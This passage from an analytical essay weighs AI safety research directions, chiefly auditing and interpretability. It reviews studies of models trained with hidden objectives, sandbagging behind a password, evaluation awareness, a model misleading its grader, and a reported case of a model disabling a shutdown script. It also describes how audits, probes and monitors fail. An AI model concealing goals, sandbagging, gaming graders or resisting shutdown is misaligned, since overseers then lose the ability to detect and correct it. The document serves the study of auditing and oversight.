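| Present audit plan | 4% | 16% |
| Better audit plan | 16% | 64% |

The interaction is 64 − 16 − 16 + 4 = 36 percentage points. With one model in ten misaligned, this gives the 0.036 of risk found earlier.

Leaving out conditions can hide the interaction completely. Better tools produce a gain of 48 points in a well-planned audit and 12 in a badly planned one, but a researcher who measures only one of these gains has not measured an interaction. Comparing audits that have both improvements with audits that have neither shows a gain of 60 points, which would look the same if the tools alone were responsible. Most published studies have only two or three of the four conditions, probably in part because estimating an interaction as precisely as a simple difference between two conditions takes about four times as many audits.

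### The hidden-objective game

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, in which teams of people audited a model that the researchers had trained to have a hidden objective. Its training text included invented research claiming that reward models, which score a model's answers during training, give higher scores to answers with certain odd features, such as chocolate in recipes. The model learned to add these features to its answers and to conceal its reason for doing so.

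*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it. Those three had the training data and the model's weights, the numbers that make up the network. Interpretability tools need those weights. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not find the objective.

The game therefore compares teams that had both the weights and the training data with a team that had neither. No team had only one of the two, so we can't tell whether interpretability contributed anything that searching the training documents would not have. The sample is also very small. If access made no difference and exactly one team was bound to fail, there was still a one in four chance that it would be the team without access.

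Later researchers replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can repeat an audit many times. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave such agents a new interpretability tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), and had them look for the same hidden objective. Activations are the lists of numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. An NLA uses one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about the activation.

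Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, reports that agents with an NLA found the root of the problem in 12–15% of audits, four to five times as often as agents without one. That implies a baseline of about 3%, so the tool adds roughly ten percentage points, but most audits still fail. Agents with an NLA could also succeed without the training data, unlike agents in earlier work, which suggests that the tool is partly a substitute for access to data. Measuring this would require success rates with the tool, with the data, with both and with neither.

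### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare auditing tools on many models. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and faking solutions to impossible programming problems.

Each behaviour appears in four versions. The researchers taught it through either example conversations or documents that describe the model as having it. They then trained the model not to confess, either mildly, using only examples of good concealment, or more strongly, by also penalising confessions.

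The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. After writing 25,000 tokens (word fragments), it had to name ten candidate behaviours, and the audit succeeded if another model judged any of them correct. The auditor examined each model 16 times with each of 13 tool configurations, for a total of 11,648 audits.

| What the agent had | Audits that succeeded |
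|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and a plain sampling tool | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and a sampling tool with prompts from an auxiliary model | 51.6–58.0% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The sampling tools get text from a model in unusual ways, without using its internals. With prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the model's answer. With user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. With text completion, the model continues raw text outside any conversation. Each tool barely helped the agent until an auxiliary model wrote the prompts, which raised success to 16 to 23 points above ordinary chat.

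The tools and the help with writing prompts look strongly complementary, but no configuration tested this by giving the same help to an agent that had only ordinary chat. For text completion, the interaction is positive if a chat-only agent with that help would have succeeded in fewer than about 59% of audits. For prefilling, the weakest of the three, the limit is about 52%.

Help with writing prompts might improve audits considerably by itself. The auxiliary model can generate 100 test scenarios in one call, and the answers don't count towards the agent's 25,000 tokens, so the agent sees much more of the model's behaviour. A hundred well-chosen ordinary questions would also reveal a lot. But assisted text completion succeeded in more than 80% of audits of document-trained models and had much smaller gains on other models. This suggests that the tool itself matters, because continuing raw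 text resembles what the document-trained models did in training.

Petri, an automated auditor that turns preset instructions into long conversations, is the closest match to the missing condition. An agent that could read summaries of the 50 most worrying conversations succeeded in only 30.9% of audits. But this is a poor substitute for the missing condition, because the instructions mostly concerned high-stakes sabotage and the agent could not change them. Testing the missing condition itself would take one more configuration and 896 runs. If runs were independent, the estimate of the interaction would have a standard error of about three percentage points, which is small enough to be useful.

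Petri also illustrates coverage without complementarity. Agents given its summaries identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents using ordinary chat. But they identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37 runs, compared with 60 for ordinary chat. Running the two kinds of audit separately and pooling their guesses would probably catch more than either does alone.

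### When did looking inside the model help?

Five of the AuditBench configurations used white-box tools, which read or alter a model's activations. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) break an activation into components that researchers can label with concepts. The logit lens converts activations from partway through the model's computation into predictions of the next word. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* reports that these oracles uncovered secrets that researchers had trained into models. The other two white-box configurations used steering, in which researchers add a fixed pattern, called a steering vector, to the activations to change the model's behaviour in a particular way.

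The five tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the milder training against confession. They left success at about 34% on conversation-trained models with the same training. With the stronger training, the tools lowered success by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on conversation-trained ones.

Some tools had large effects that don't show up in the averages. One document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. Ordinary chat exposed this in 1 of 16 runs. SAEs raised the number to 8 and activation oracles to 14, by prompting the agent to ask about AI policy. But assisted prefilling and assisted text completion, neither of which looks inside the model, each reached 15. No white-box tool helped to find another behaviour, giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, while assisted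 user sampling found it in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

White-box methods helped on the models that were already easiest to audit, where the success rate averaged 51.3% across all tools. They made audits worse on the hardest group, where the average was 22.2%. An auditor would instead want tools that succeed where conversation fails. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a similar result for models with planted biases in clinical settings. Black-box audits succeeded mostly on models that put the bias into words (a correlation of 0.79), and much the same properties predicted success whichever tools the auditor had.

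Neither study tests white-box tools under all four conditions (neither tools nor conversation, conversation alone, tools alone, and both). Both compare conversation alone with conversation plus a tool. *How to train your model organism* defends this choice by arguing that an auditor who can read activations can almost certainly prompt the model too. That describes practice fairly, but the comparison doesn't show how tools and conversation interact. For the document-trained models, the tools added 6.7 points to conversation. If an agent with only the tools would beat blind guessing by more than 6.7 points, the tools and conversation are substitutes.

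Sheshadri and colleagues also gave each tool's outputs to the same model that ran the agent, without letting it question the target, and asked for ten guesses. Some tools did well on this test but didn't improve the agent's results in full audits. The two sets of outputs came from different prompts, so the success rates aren't strictly comparable. Still, if a tool works well alone but adds little to conversation, either the agent could have gotten most of the same evidence through conversation, or it fails to use the evidence the tool provides.

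### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for this difference between a tool's standalone performance and its usefulness to an agent, and they find three causes.

Agents often don't use good tools, or use them badly. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. With prefilling, agents tended to start the model's answer with words it would probably have produced anyway, so the prefill revealed little.

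A noisy tool can also displace better work. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with ordinary chat, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from Petri. Steering towards honesty did more harm, because steered models often confess to faults they don't have. The agents noticed that the steered and unsteered answers differed and investigated the false confessions.

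Agents can fail to identify a behaviour even when they have good evidence of it. For the model that fakes programming solutions, SAEs found features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was the right area, but the agents then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. The same happened with black-box evidence when summaries of a model that grows more enthusiastic over a conversation plainly described the escalation, but agents mistook it for flattery.

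These failures suggest that a tool can substitute for one part of an audit and complement another. It overlaps with evidence from conversation, but it depends on the auditor's ability to call it, discount its noise and turn its output into a hypothesis. In fault-tree terms, the auditor's skill is a separate event under the same OR gate as the tools, like the untrained auditors in the earlier group example. An experiment that varies the tools while the auditor stays weak will find that the tools are worth little, which would be true only until the auditor improves.

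It is hard to say how temporary this is. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that careful packaging of tools may matter less as agents improve, but they also had to filter the SAE and oracle outputs repeatedly before the agents could use them, and the oracles are still unreliable. Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four oracles and found that they answered 17% to 65% of samples correctly. For free-text answers, the best way to estimate accuracy was to ask the oracle twenty times and see how often its answers agreed. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, improved oracle training to reduce invented and vague answers, but the gains in capability were marginal.

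Training an oracle on the model it is meant to examine can make the oracle less reliable. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) trained oracles on activations from models that conceal a secret word, and the oracles developed a blind spot for that word. The oracle and the model then share a cause of failure, which is the worst case for a safeguard.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

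All these audits concern behaviour that researchers deliberately put into a model. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested the same kinds of tool on behaviour that arose naturally and found no benefit.

The researchers began by looking for odd behaviour in models' answers to real users' prompts. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B was explaining a short program and misstated the range of numbers the program could produce. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 answers when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min". After the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30, so the misleading names had evidently caused the error.

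Karvonen and colleagues used thousands of such investigations to build a prediction test. An AI agent was given the original conversation and a claim that a particular edit would change the behaviour, and had to estimate the probability that the claim was true. True claims described edits that had changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and false ones described edits that had changed it by at most 15. Some agents had only this information, while others could also query an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times.

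None of the tools improved the predictions. The main agent was Claude Opus 4.8, and the result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings for each tool overnight, but the tools still did not help. A weak agent is therefore a less convincing explanation here than in AuditBench, which used a much smaller model. Several of the researchers had helped to develop the oracles or the NLAs, so they had no obvious reason to want a null result.

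The agents did use the tools, and sometimes a tool revealed something important, such as an answer that the model had memorised. But misleading or incomplete outputs cancelled out these gains. The outputs usually mentioned both the feature that an edit would change and the behaviour, without connecting them. For claims about edits that did change the behaviour, the NLA's outputs included the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

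Planted behaviours are easier to audit, perhaps because narrow training on one odd behaviour leaves concepts in the activations that are unrelated to the current conversation, so an auditor can look for anything out of place. For instance, a model that conceals a secret word often has that word active just before it answers. The cause of a natural error such as Gemma's is in the prompt, where nothing looks out of place. If this explanation is right, AuditBench overstates what these tools would add to an audit of an ordinary model. A hidden aim that emerged in training could resemble either a planted behaviour or a natural error.

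The study compares the conversation alone with the conversation plus a tool, but it doesn't test the tool alone. It also excludes the combination most likely to be complementary, which is reading activations and editing the prompt. Agents could read activations but could not edit the prompt, because running the edit would have given them the answer. In a real audit, auditors could use a tool to decide which edits to try, then run those edits to test what the tool suggested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using NLAs this way. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. That led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the answers.

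Karvonen and colleagues doubt that the tool was necessary even there. They took four published cases in which an NLA had suggested a cause and described only the behaviour to Claude Opus, which could guess the cause each time. Guessing is easier when someone has already picked out the behaviour and described it well, and four cases are very few. The comparison is still useful, because a tool that generates hypotheses adds little if the auditor would have thought of them anyway. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, also concludes that current tools don't clearly help agents, though it appears to rely on the same experiment.

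### A correct probe that the auditors didn't trust

A third kind of audit looks for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), a study led by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes a contest between two teams of researchers. The red team prepared five models, two of which performed below their ability on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team could give them harmless quirks to cause false alarms. The blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

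In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers used to detect signs of deception in a model's activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and labelling all three honest models as sandbaggers. In the second phase, it had 80 more hours and could also train the models, which raised its score to two out of five.

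The probes had correctly identified the sandbagger that the blue team missed. Its deception scores were high across many tests, and no other model's scores were as consistent. But the probes also reacted to harmless quirks, such as overuse of double negatives, so the team didn't know whether high scores reflected deception. It relied instead on its black-box evidence, which led it to the wrong conclusion.

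Taylor and colleagues found afterwards that checking which words set off the probes could have given the team more confidence in some of them. One probe made an honest model look suspicious, and comparing its scores with a larger and more varied set of ordinary conversations would have removed that suspicion. The probe's value in this game depended on validation that nobody had done, which is the same relation that A has to T in the three-event example. The team did test the probe for the other sandbagger, found that it didn't work, and so ignored its readings.

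The best method in the second phase was training each model on a single correct answer to a test question. This restored the full performance of the sandbagger that the team had missed. The team ran out of time to try it on the other sandbagger's test, but the researchers later confirmed that it would have exposed that model too. Training also improved some honest models, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. A detector is less valuable to a developer who only wants an accurate measure of capability, because removing the sandbagging is enough. Models with a password may be easier to fix this way than models that underperform for reasons of their own.

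No part of the game isolates the effect of interpretability. The blue team had both black-box methods and probes in the first phase, and no team examined the five final models using only black-box methods or only probes. Taylor and colleagues say they can't estimate detection rates from one blue team and ten models, including those in a practice round.

### Can interpretability clear a model?

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, has argued that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI. Researchers can gather evidence for a particular suspicion, but they can't show that a model contains no deceptive mechanism unless they know they have missed nothing. Current methods are noisy and explain only part of what a model computes, and a capable model might represent its intentions in a form they don't detect. He recommends using several imperfect defences, including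 interpretability.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team takes a similar position. It thinks interpretability is good at producing qualitative insights but weak on completeness and precision. The team therefore wants to find out why a model took a particular suspicious action, and to help with the weak points of other safety work, rather than try to prove that a model is aligned.

This argument limits how far interpretability can lower t, but interpretability and audit design are still complementary in principle. If the best achievable tools cut t from 0.8 to 0.5 instead of 0.2, the interaction in the three-event example falls from 0.036 to 0.018 but stays positive. It could turn negative if auditors treated a clean reading as proof and stopped looking. The three-event model leaves this out, but the agents that asked fewer questions after reading Petri's summaries show that access to a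 tool can change how an auditor works.

### When a model recognises the test

Behavioural evaluations put a model in a situation where it could misbehave and record what it does. Evaluators assume that the model would do the same in real use. Evaluation awareness undermines this assumption, because a model may behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of one frontier model because the model so often mentioned being tested.

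A test can still be valid when the model recognises it as one. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by the task itself from suspicion caused by the artificial environment. A model given control of something dangerous might suspect a test in real use as well. If so, its behaviour under suspicion is representative of real use, and evaluators should worry mainly about cues that exist only in the test environment.

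Evaluators can count how often a model says it is being tested, but a model can recognise a test without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for such cases in Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one test, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him or mention a test, but the NLA's descriptions of its activations included the idea that someone had constructed the scenario to manipulate it. Passing a test under those conditions is weak evidence of how the model would act if it believed the situation was real.

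To measure this, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each transcript, generated an NLA description at each one, and counted the transcript as showing test awareness if any description clearly referred to a test. Nobody can observe what the model believed, so they checked whether the measure changed as expected. The measured rate was higher on tests than in real use, and it fell when they rewrote the tests to be more realistic. Among 50 transcripts of real programming work, the method flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* gives a rate below 1% for ordinary conversations with Claude, while Dubach reports 26% for a standard programming benchmark.

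NLA descriptions often include false details about the text the model is reading, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to general themes and to claims that recur across several tokens. An activation oracle may favour whichever option comes last, so *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks its oracle twice whether the model believes it is in evaluation or deployment, reversing the options the second time. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* warns that probes may respond to a prompt's format instead of its meaning.

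Internal measures can still work when asking the model fails. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) rewrote test prompts so that models did worse than chance when asked whether they were in a test. A probe on the same model's activations still separated test prompts from non-test prompts almost perfectly.

Anthropic has used such tools in several pre-release assessments. In assessing Claude Mythos Preview, it used an NLA to examine a case in which the model had broken an instruction not to use macros and then labelled its program as macro-free. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model was thinking about how to mislead its grader, although it had written nothing to that effect. The system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5, the reports published with each model, also describe using interpretability to look for unspoken awareness. Karvonen and colleagues note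 that the cards hedge most of these findings because they cannot be checked independently.

### Suppressing evaluation awareness

Steering goes further than detection and tries to make the model behave during a test as it would in deployment. Hua and colleagues (2025) tried this on a model whose behaviour they understood because they had trained it to behave differently in tests. It added type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, when it recognised a test, but tended to omit them in ordinary use. They built a steering vector from the model as it was before this training. With the vector added, the model wrote code as it would in deployment, even when the prompt contained a cue it had learned to associate with tests.

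Here, the results of the two conditions missing from other studies can be deduced without an experiment. Steering without a behavioural test produces no evidence about misbehaviour, and neither does doing nothing, so both conditions have a success rate of zero. Any gain from adding steering to a test is therefore entirely due to the interaction between the two. If there is such a gain, this is the clearest case of complementarity between interpretability and evaluation.

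In the three-event example, T can be the event that the evaluators examine the right behaviour but the model recognises the test and behaves well. Steering lowers t, and choosing better what to test lowers a. Making tests more realistic also lowers t, so it is closer to a substitute for steering, like a second filter on the same route to harm. Google DeepMind's team still favours using both, because it expects models to recognise even realistic tests eventually and thinks steering has different weaknesses.

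Results on models without planted behaviour are mixed. Anthropic suppressed evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that misaligned behaviour increased in some tests, which suggests that ordinary testing had missed some of it. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) applied Hua and colleagues' steering method to two models and found no increase in self-preserving behaviour in either. Perhaps evaluation awareness wasn't reducing this behaviour, or perhaps the steering didn't remove the relevant awareness. The paper also found that Claude Haiku 4.5 showed signs of awareness in 42.6% of cases and self-preservation in only 12.7%. It did not run a steering experiment on that model, so it could not establish whether self-preservation would remain as low if the model were unaware of being tested.

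Steering has side effects that can be mistaken for results. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, steering changed a small Llama model's behaviour on three tasks. Random vectors of matching size did not reproduce the changes, so the vector's direction mattered. But steering also slightly reduced the model's accuracy on general tasks. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) steered a model towards evaluation awareness, and the model occasionally claimed that its job was to administer an evaluation.

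The same paper distinguishes a model's suspicion that the user is testing what it can do from its suspicion that the user is testing whether it will refuse. A single steering vector may mix the two. The paper links the first suspicion to compliance, so suppressing it could make a model refuse more. Suppressing the second could make the model refuse less, so steering against both could raise or lower refusals on a safety test. An evaluator who sees no change after steering would need to measure the two separately before concluding that awareness made no difference.

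## When does ranking directions one at a time misvalue enabling and foundational work?

Enabling research mainly makes other work more effective. For example, steering a model against evaluation awareness improves safety only by making behavioural tests more informative. Foundational research is enabling research that seeks general understanding, for example of how neural networks represent concepts, before anyone knows who will use the results.

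A simple argument suggests that one-at-a-time rankings undervalue both. It has three premises:

1. The ranking holds all other work at its present level.
2. Enabling work acts mainly through other work.
3. That other work will improve.

If all three premises are true, the ranking evaluates enabling work under conditions that will soon be out of date and scores it too low. The first two premises are fairly easy to check, but the third requires more than it seems to.

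### What the ranking assumes about other work

Fussell-Vesely importance (FV), risk achievement worth (RAW) and Birnbaum importance all hold other work at its present level by definition, whereas total-order importance assumes that all the other work has already succeeded. Informal judgments may also allow for future progress. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes choosing "proxy tasks", problems in today's models that stand in for those its interpretability team expects in future models. Anyone raising the score of enabling work should first check whether the score already includes expected progress, to avoid counting that progress twice.

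An analyst can test whether a direction acts mainly through other work by asking what it would achieve if that other work never changed. In the three-event example, audit design removes 0.012 of risk with the present tools and 0.048 with better ones, so three quarters of its potential value depends on better tools.

Interpretability has a similar role in real projects. Google DeepMind proposes comparing a model before and after a safety technique is applied, to show the technique's developers what it changed. It also suggests that interpretability researchers could work out what might stop a model's written reasoning from being a useful guide to its behaviour, which would help the people who monitor that reasoning.

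The Google DeepMind team's main example is Anthropic's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 against evaluation awareness, which raised the measured rate of misaligned behaviour from 0% to about 8%. The team cautions that a steering vector might contain concepts related to misalignment and so cause the behaviour it seems to uncover, though the team doubts this happened here.

The example supports the premise for one tool, not for interpretability research as a whole. The best steering vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which had taken the field far more effort, did no better.

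### When a necessary part scores zero

The undervaluation is most extreme when the tools always fail. If t is 1 in the three-event example, the formula becomes R = m(a + 1 − a) = m, so the risk is 0.1 however good the audit plan is. Audit failure then has an FV of 0, a RAW of 1 and a Birnbaum importance of 0, which are the lowest scores possible. But eliminating both audit failure and tool failure would reduce the risk from 0.1 to zero.

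The scores are correct, since a better audit plan achieves nothing when the tools reveal nothing. But an event unrelated to the catastrophe would get the same three scores as audit failure, and a funder who drops everything that scores zero would drop both. Joint importance distinguishes them, because it is −m, or −0.1, for audit failure and tool failure whatever the value of t, while an unrelated event has a joint importance of zero with every other event.

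Ranking again after each grant sometimes solves the problem. When t is 1, tool failure still has an FV of 0.2, because the present audit plan covers the right behaviour a fifth of the time. A funder might therefore pay for better tools, rank again, and find that audit design would now remove 0.048. But if the audit plan also never covers the right behaviour (a = 1), both events score zero, and re-ranking will not get either funded.

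Some real tools may be close to this position. Karvonen and colleagues found that interpretability tools added nothing to an agent's predictions about naturally occurring behaviour. A result like that gives a tool a score near zero, but it doesn't show whether the tool is useless or needs something else to be useful, such as an auditor who can edit the prompt and test the tool's suggestions.

### How likely must the missing part be?

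Suppose a funder can pay for only one direction, and someone else will supply better tools with probability π. Audit design removes 0.012 without the tools and 0.048 with them, so its expected value is

0.012 + 0.036π.

Training removes 0.048 without the tools and 0.042 with them, so its expected value is

0.048 − 0.006π.

| Probability that someone else supplies the tools | Value of audit design | Value of training |
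|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.012 | 0.048 |
| 25% | 0.021 | 0.0465 |
| 50% | 0.030 | 0.045 |
| 75% | 0.039 | 0.0435 |
| 100% | 0.048 | 0.042 |

The two are equal when 0.042π = 0.036, which gives π = 6/7, or about 86%. Audit design is the better choice only when π is higher than that. When π is 50%, the ranking undervalues audit design by a factor of 2.5 but still puts the right direction first. So it is much easier to show that a score is too low than to show that it leads to a bad decision.

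The break-even point depends heavily on how much training cuts m. If training cut m by a quarter instead of a half, audit design would be the better choice whenever π exceeded about 31%. If training cut m by more than 57%, audit design would be the worse choice even if the tools were certain to arrive.

The tools also have to arrive in time. Suppose the risk is spread evenly over ten years, both directions take effect at once, and better tools are certain to come eventually. The share of the ten years left when the tools arrive then replaces π, so they would have to arrive within about 17 months for audit design to beat training. A funder might do better to pay for training now and audit design later, unless good audit plans take years to develop and the work has to start before the tools exist.

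So far π has been the same whichever grant the funder makes. But toolmakers have more reason to build something when auditors are ready to use it, so a grant for audit design might itself make the tools more likely. The funder can then include the tools' own contribution in the comparison. If the tools would arrive with probability 50% after a grant for training, a grant for audit design would have to raise that to about 81% to be the better choice. If nobody would build the tools otherwise, the audit design grant would still have to raise the probability to 75%. An effect that large is possible when a funder knows the toolmakers personally, but the funder would need evidence for it.

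A funder who can pay for both audit design and interpretability doesn't have to guess what anyone else will do. The pair removes 0.060, while training with either one removes 0.054. But buying both doesn't ensure that both succeed. If each project succeeds independently with probability s and otherwise achieves nothing, the two options are worth

audit design and interpretability: 0.024s + 0.036s²
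training and audit design: 0.060s − 0.006s².

Interpretability with audit design is worth more than training with audit design only if s, the probability that audit design succeeds, exceeds 6/7. This is the same break-even as before because both options include audit design, so the funder is choosing between interpretability and training. At s = 50%, the interpretability pair is worth 0.021 and the training pair 0.0285. Research rarely succeeds as often as 6/7 of the time, so complementarity between two directions isn't always a reason to fund both.

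### How enabling work gets overvalued

Someone could make the opposite mistake with the same arithmetic. An advocate of audit design might quote its value with good tools, 0.048, which is four times too high if the tools never arrive. Total-order importance also assumes good tools, so it has the same weakness when used to judge a single grant.

The error grows with the number of missing parts. An audit might depend on tools, trained auditors, access to the model and a developer willing to delay a release. If each of the four has an independent 80% chance of being in place, all four will be in place only 41% of the time, even though each looks likely enough when an advocate discusses it separately.

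Crediting a direction with the whole joint gain is worse. Audit design is worth at most 0.048 here, even if the tools are certain, because the tools would have removed 0.012 of the 0.060 without it. Crediting it with the full 0.060 makes it seem to beat training by a wide margin at any value of π.

Advocates can also forget that a simpler method might enable the same work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a case in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving a series of maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. This looked like self-preservation, but the model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that shutdown took top priority, the model always complied. They had planned to examine the model's internals only if simpler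 methods failed, and didn't need to.

The right comparison for enabling research is with the next best way of enabling the same work. In the three-event example, suppose the audit plan is already good (a = 0.2). Research that cuts t from 0.8 to 0.2 then removes 0.048. But if a simple method would have cut t to 0.3 anyway, the research removes only 0.008 more.

### When nobody knows who the users will be

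All these calculations start from a named user. Foundational research often has none, and an analyst can't put a probability on a complement that nobody has identified. Anthropic's *Interpretability Dreams* (2023) acknowledges that because its researchers had concentrated on foundational issues, their longer-term path had "often been obscure".

Economists have studied a similar problem in technology. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies*, describe technologies such as the steam engine, the electric motor and semiconductors, which many industries use, which keep improving, and which make the users' own research more productive. They call this last property "innovational complementarities" and define it with a mixed derivative, like joint importance. If V is the payoff to an industry, z the quality of the general technology and T the level of the industry's own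 technology, then

∂²V / ∂z∂T > 0.

An extra dollar of the industry's own research is worth more when z is higher. The sign is positive because V measures a benefit rather than a harm such as risk.

Electric motors provided less than 5% of the power installed in American manufacturing around 1900 and more than 80% by 1930. Cheaper energy was only part of the gain. A steam engine drove machines through belts and shafts, so the machines had to be near the engine. With a small motor on each machine, owners could arrange the work in the most efficient order. Someone who estimated the motor's value by installing it in an unchanged steam-age factory would have missed most of this gain.

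The benefits can also take a long time to appear. In the growth model of *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, each new general technology leads people to invest in complementary inputs, and output grows slowly or even falls until enough of those inputs exist. An evaluation during that first phase would make the technology look like a failure.

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg show that ordinary market transactions tend to produce too little innovation in both a general technology and its applications. The supplier of the technology must charge more than its production cost to earn anything from its research, but the higher price gives its customers less reason to innovate. Each user's innovation also enlarges the market for the technology, which leads the supplier to improve it for everyone, but the user isn't paid for that benefit. The proof assumes that improving the technology doesn't increase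 the supplier's share of the total benefit, an assumption they consider plausible.

Their model usually has more than one stable outcome, and so does a variant of the three-event example. Suppose one funder can pay for audit design and another for interpretability, and each has an alternative project that would remove 0.020 of some unrelated risk. If both choose the alternative, they remove 0.040 in total. Neither gains by switching alone, because audit design or interpretability alone removes only 0.012. If both switch, they remove 0.060, and neither wants to go back. Each funder should switch if it thinks the probability that the other will switch is above 22%, so a credible promise from one might be enough to get the other to switch.

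Bresnahan and Trajtenberg describe something similar in the early electronics industry. The US Defense Department was willing to pay for components far more advanced than anyone could then make, and by promising to buy them it took on part of the suppliers' risk. This may have started the cycle in which better components led to new uses, which in turn led to better components. A safety institute could do the same for toolmakers on a small scale by promising to use any auditing tool that met a stated standard.

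The analogy has limits. Much of the underinvestment in the economic model comes from firms that can't capture the benefits of their research, whereas a philanthropic funder doesn't need to capture them. The difficulty of forecasting and coordinating with the other side does carry over. Economists also identify general-purpose technologies after they have succeeded, so the famous cases are weak evidence of how often a promising general idea becomes one. Electrification took about three decades, which may be longer than AI safety researchers have.

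Researchers who traced citations among 4.8 million US patents and 32 million scientific articles found that 80% of the articles cited at least once led forward to a patent, either directly or through other articles. Most of the linked articles and patents were two to four citation steps from the other group, so a funder who counted only the articles that patents cite directly would miss most of the connections.

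But a chain of citations doesn't show that the patent depended on the article, and patents cite earlier work mainly to mark the legal limits of an invention. The same study found that articles and patents at the boundary between science and technology had notably more impact within their own domains, which favours research closely linked to use.

Foundational alignment research is worth less when more steps must succeed before it can be used, and worth more when more directions could use it. If a result depends on three further steps, each with a 50% chance of success, it has a one-in-eight chance of reaching a particular use. But if it could help ten different directions, each with a 10% chance, there is about a 65% chance that at least one will use it. A funder who scores only one named application will count a tenth of the expected value, if the ten uses are worth the same and don't duplicate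 each other. The 65% figure assumes that the chances are independent, which they are not if the result could be wrong, because an error would make all ten uses fail together.

Unknown users of foundational work may also do harm. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists cases in which interpretability findings led to better systems. The discovery of induction heads, components that help a language model continue patterns it has already seen, led to improved versions of a rival kind of network. A method for explaining image classifiers helped its inventors build the best classifier of 2013. The listed cases show that research can have unplanned benefits, but most of them made AI more capable, and only one, better steering of language models, has an obvious use in safety. Anyone who credits foundational work for its unknown users in a risk model should also allow for the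 possibility that some of those users will increase the risk.

Existing models of AI risk do not handle any of this well. One group that mapped the main arguments about catastrophic AI risk into a single model tried to include several research agendas. The group didn't know how best to represent the help that an agenda might give to others if it fell short of its own goal. It gave each agenda a largely separate path to success, and thought this structure poorly suited to interpretability, which is part of many other proposals. With separate paths, if any one successful agenda is enough to prevent catastrophe, then catastrophe requires all of them to fail. This AND gate makes the agendas substitutes, whatever probabilities the analyst enters.

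### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

Since late 2025, interpretability researchers have argued openly about how much foundational work their field should do. Ambitious researchers aim to reverse-engineer neural networks, fully explaining how they compute their answers. Pragmatic researchers use whatever partial understanding helps with a present safety problem. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda for a podcast, reports that Nanda now thinks the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead".

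Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind base much of their case on their own experience. They spent much of 2024 on SAEs and measured progress by how accurately an SAE reproduced a model's activations for a given level of simplicity. The scores improved, but they couldn't say what a better score meant for safety. They learned far more from tasks that could prove them wrong. For instance, they had expected classifiers built on SAEs to perform better on unfamiliar data, but the classifiers mostly did not.

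The team recommends starting with a proxy task, or exploring freely for a fixed period of perhaps two weeks and then looking for a task that can confirm the findings. Its argument rests partly on AI advancing quickly, and it wants work to pay off within about ten years, with particular weight on the next two to five. But it also believes that research with regular feedback progresses faster even if human-level AI is 20 years away.

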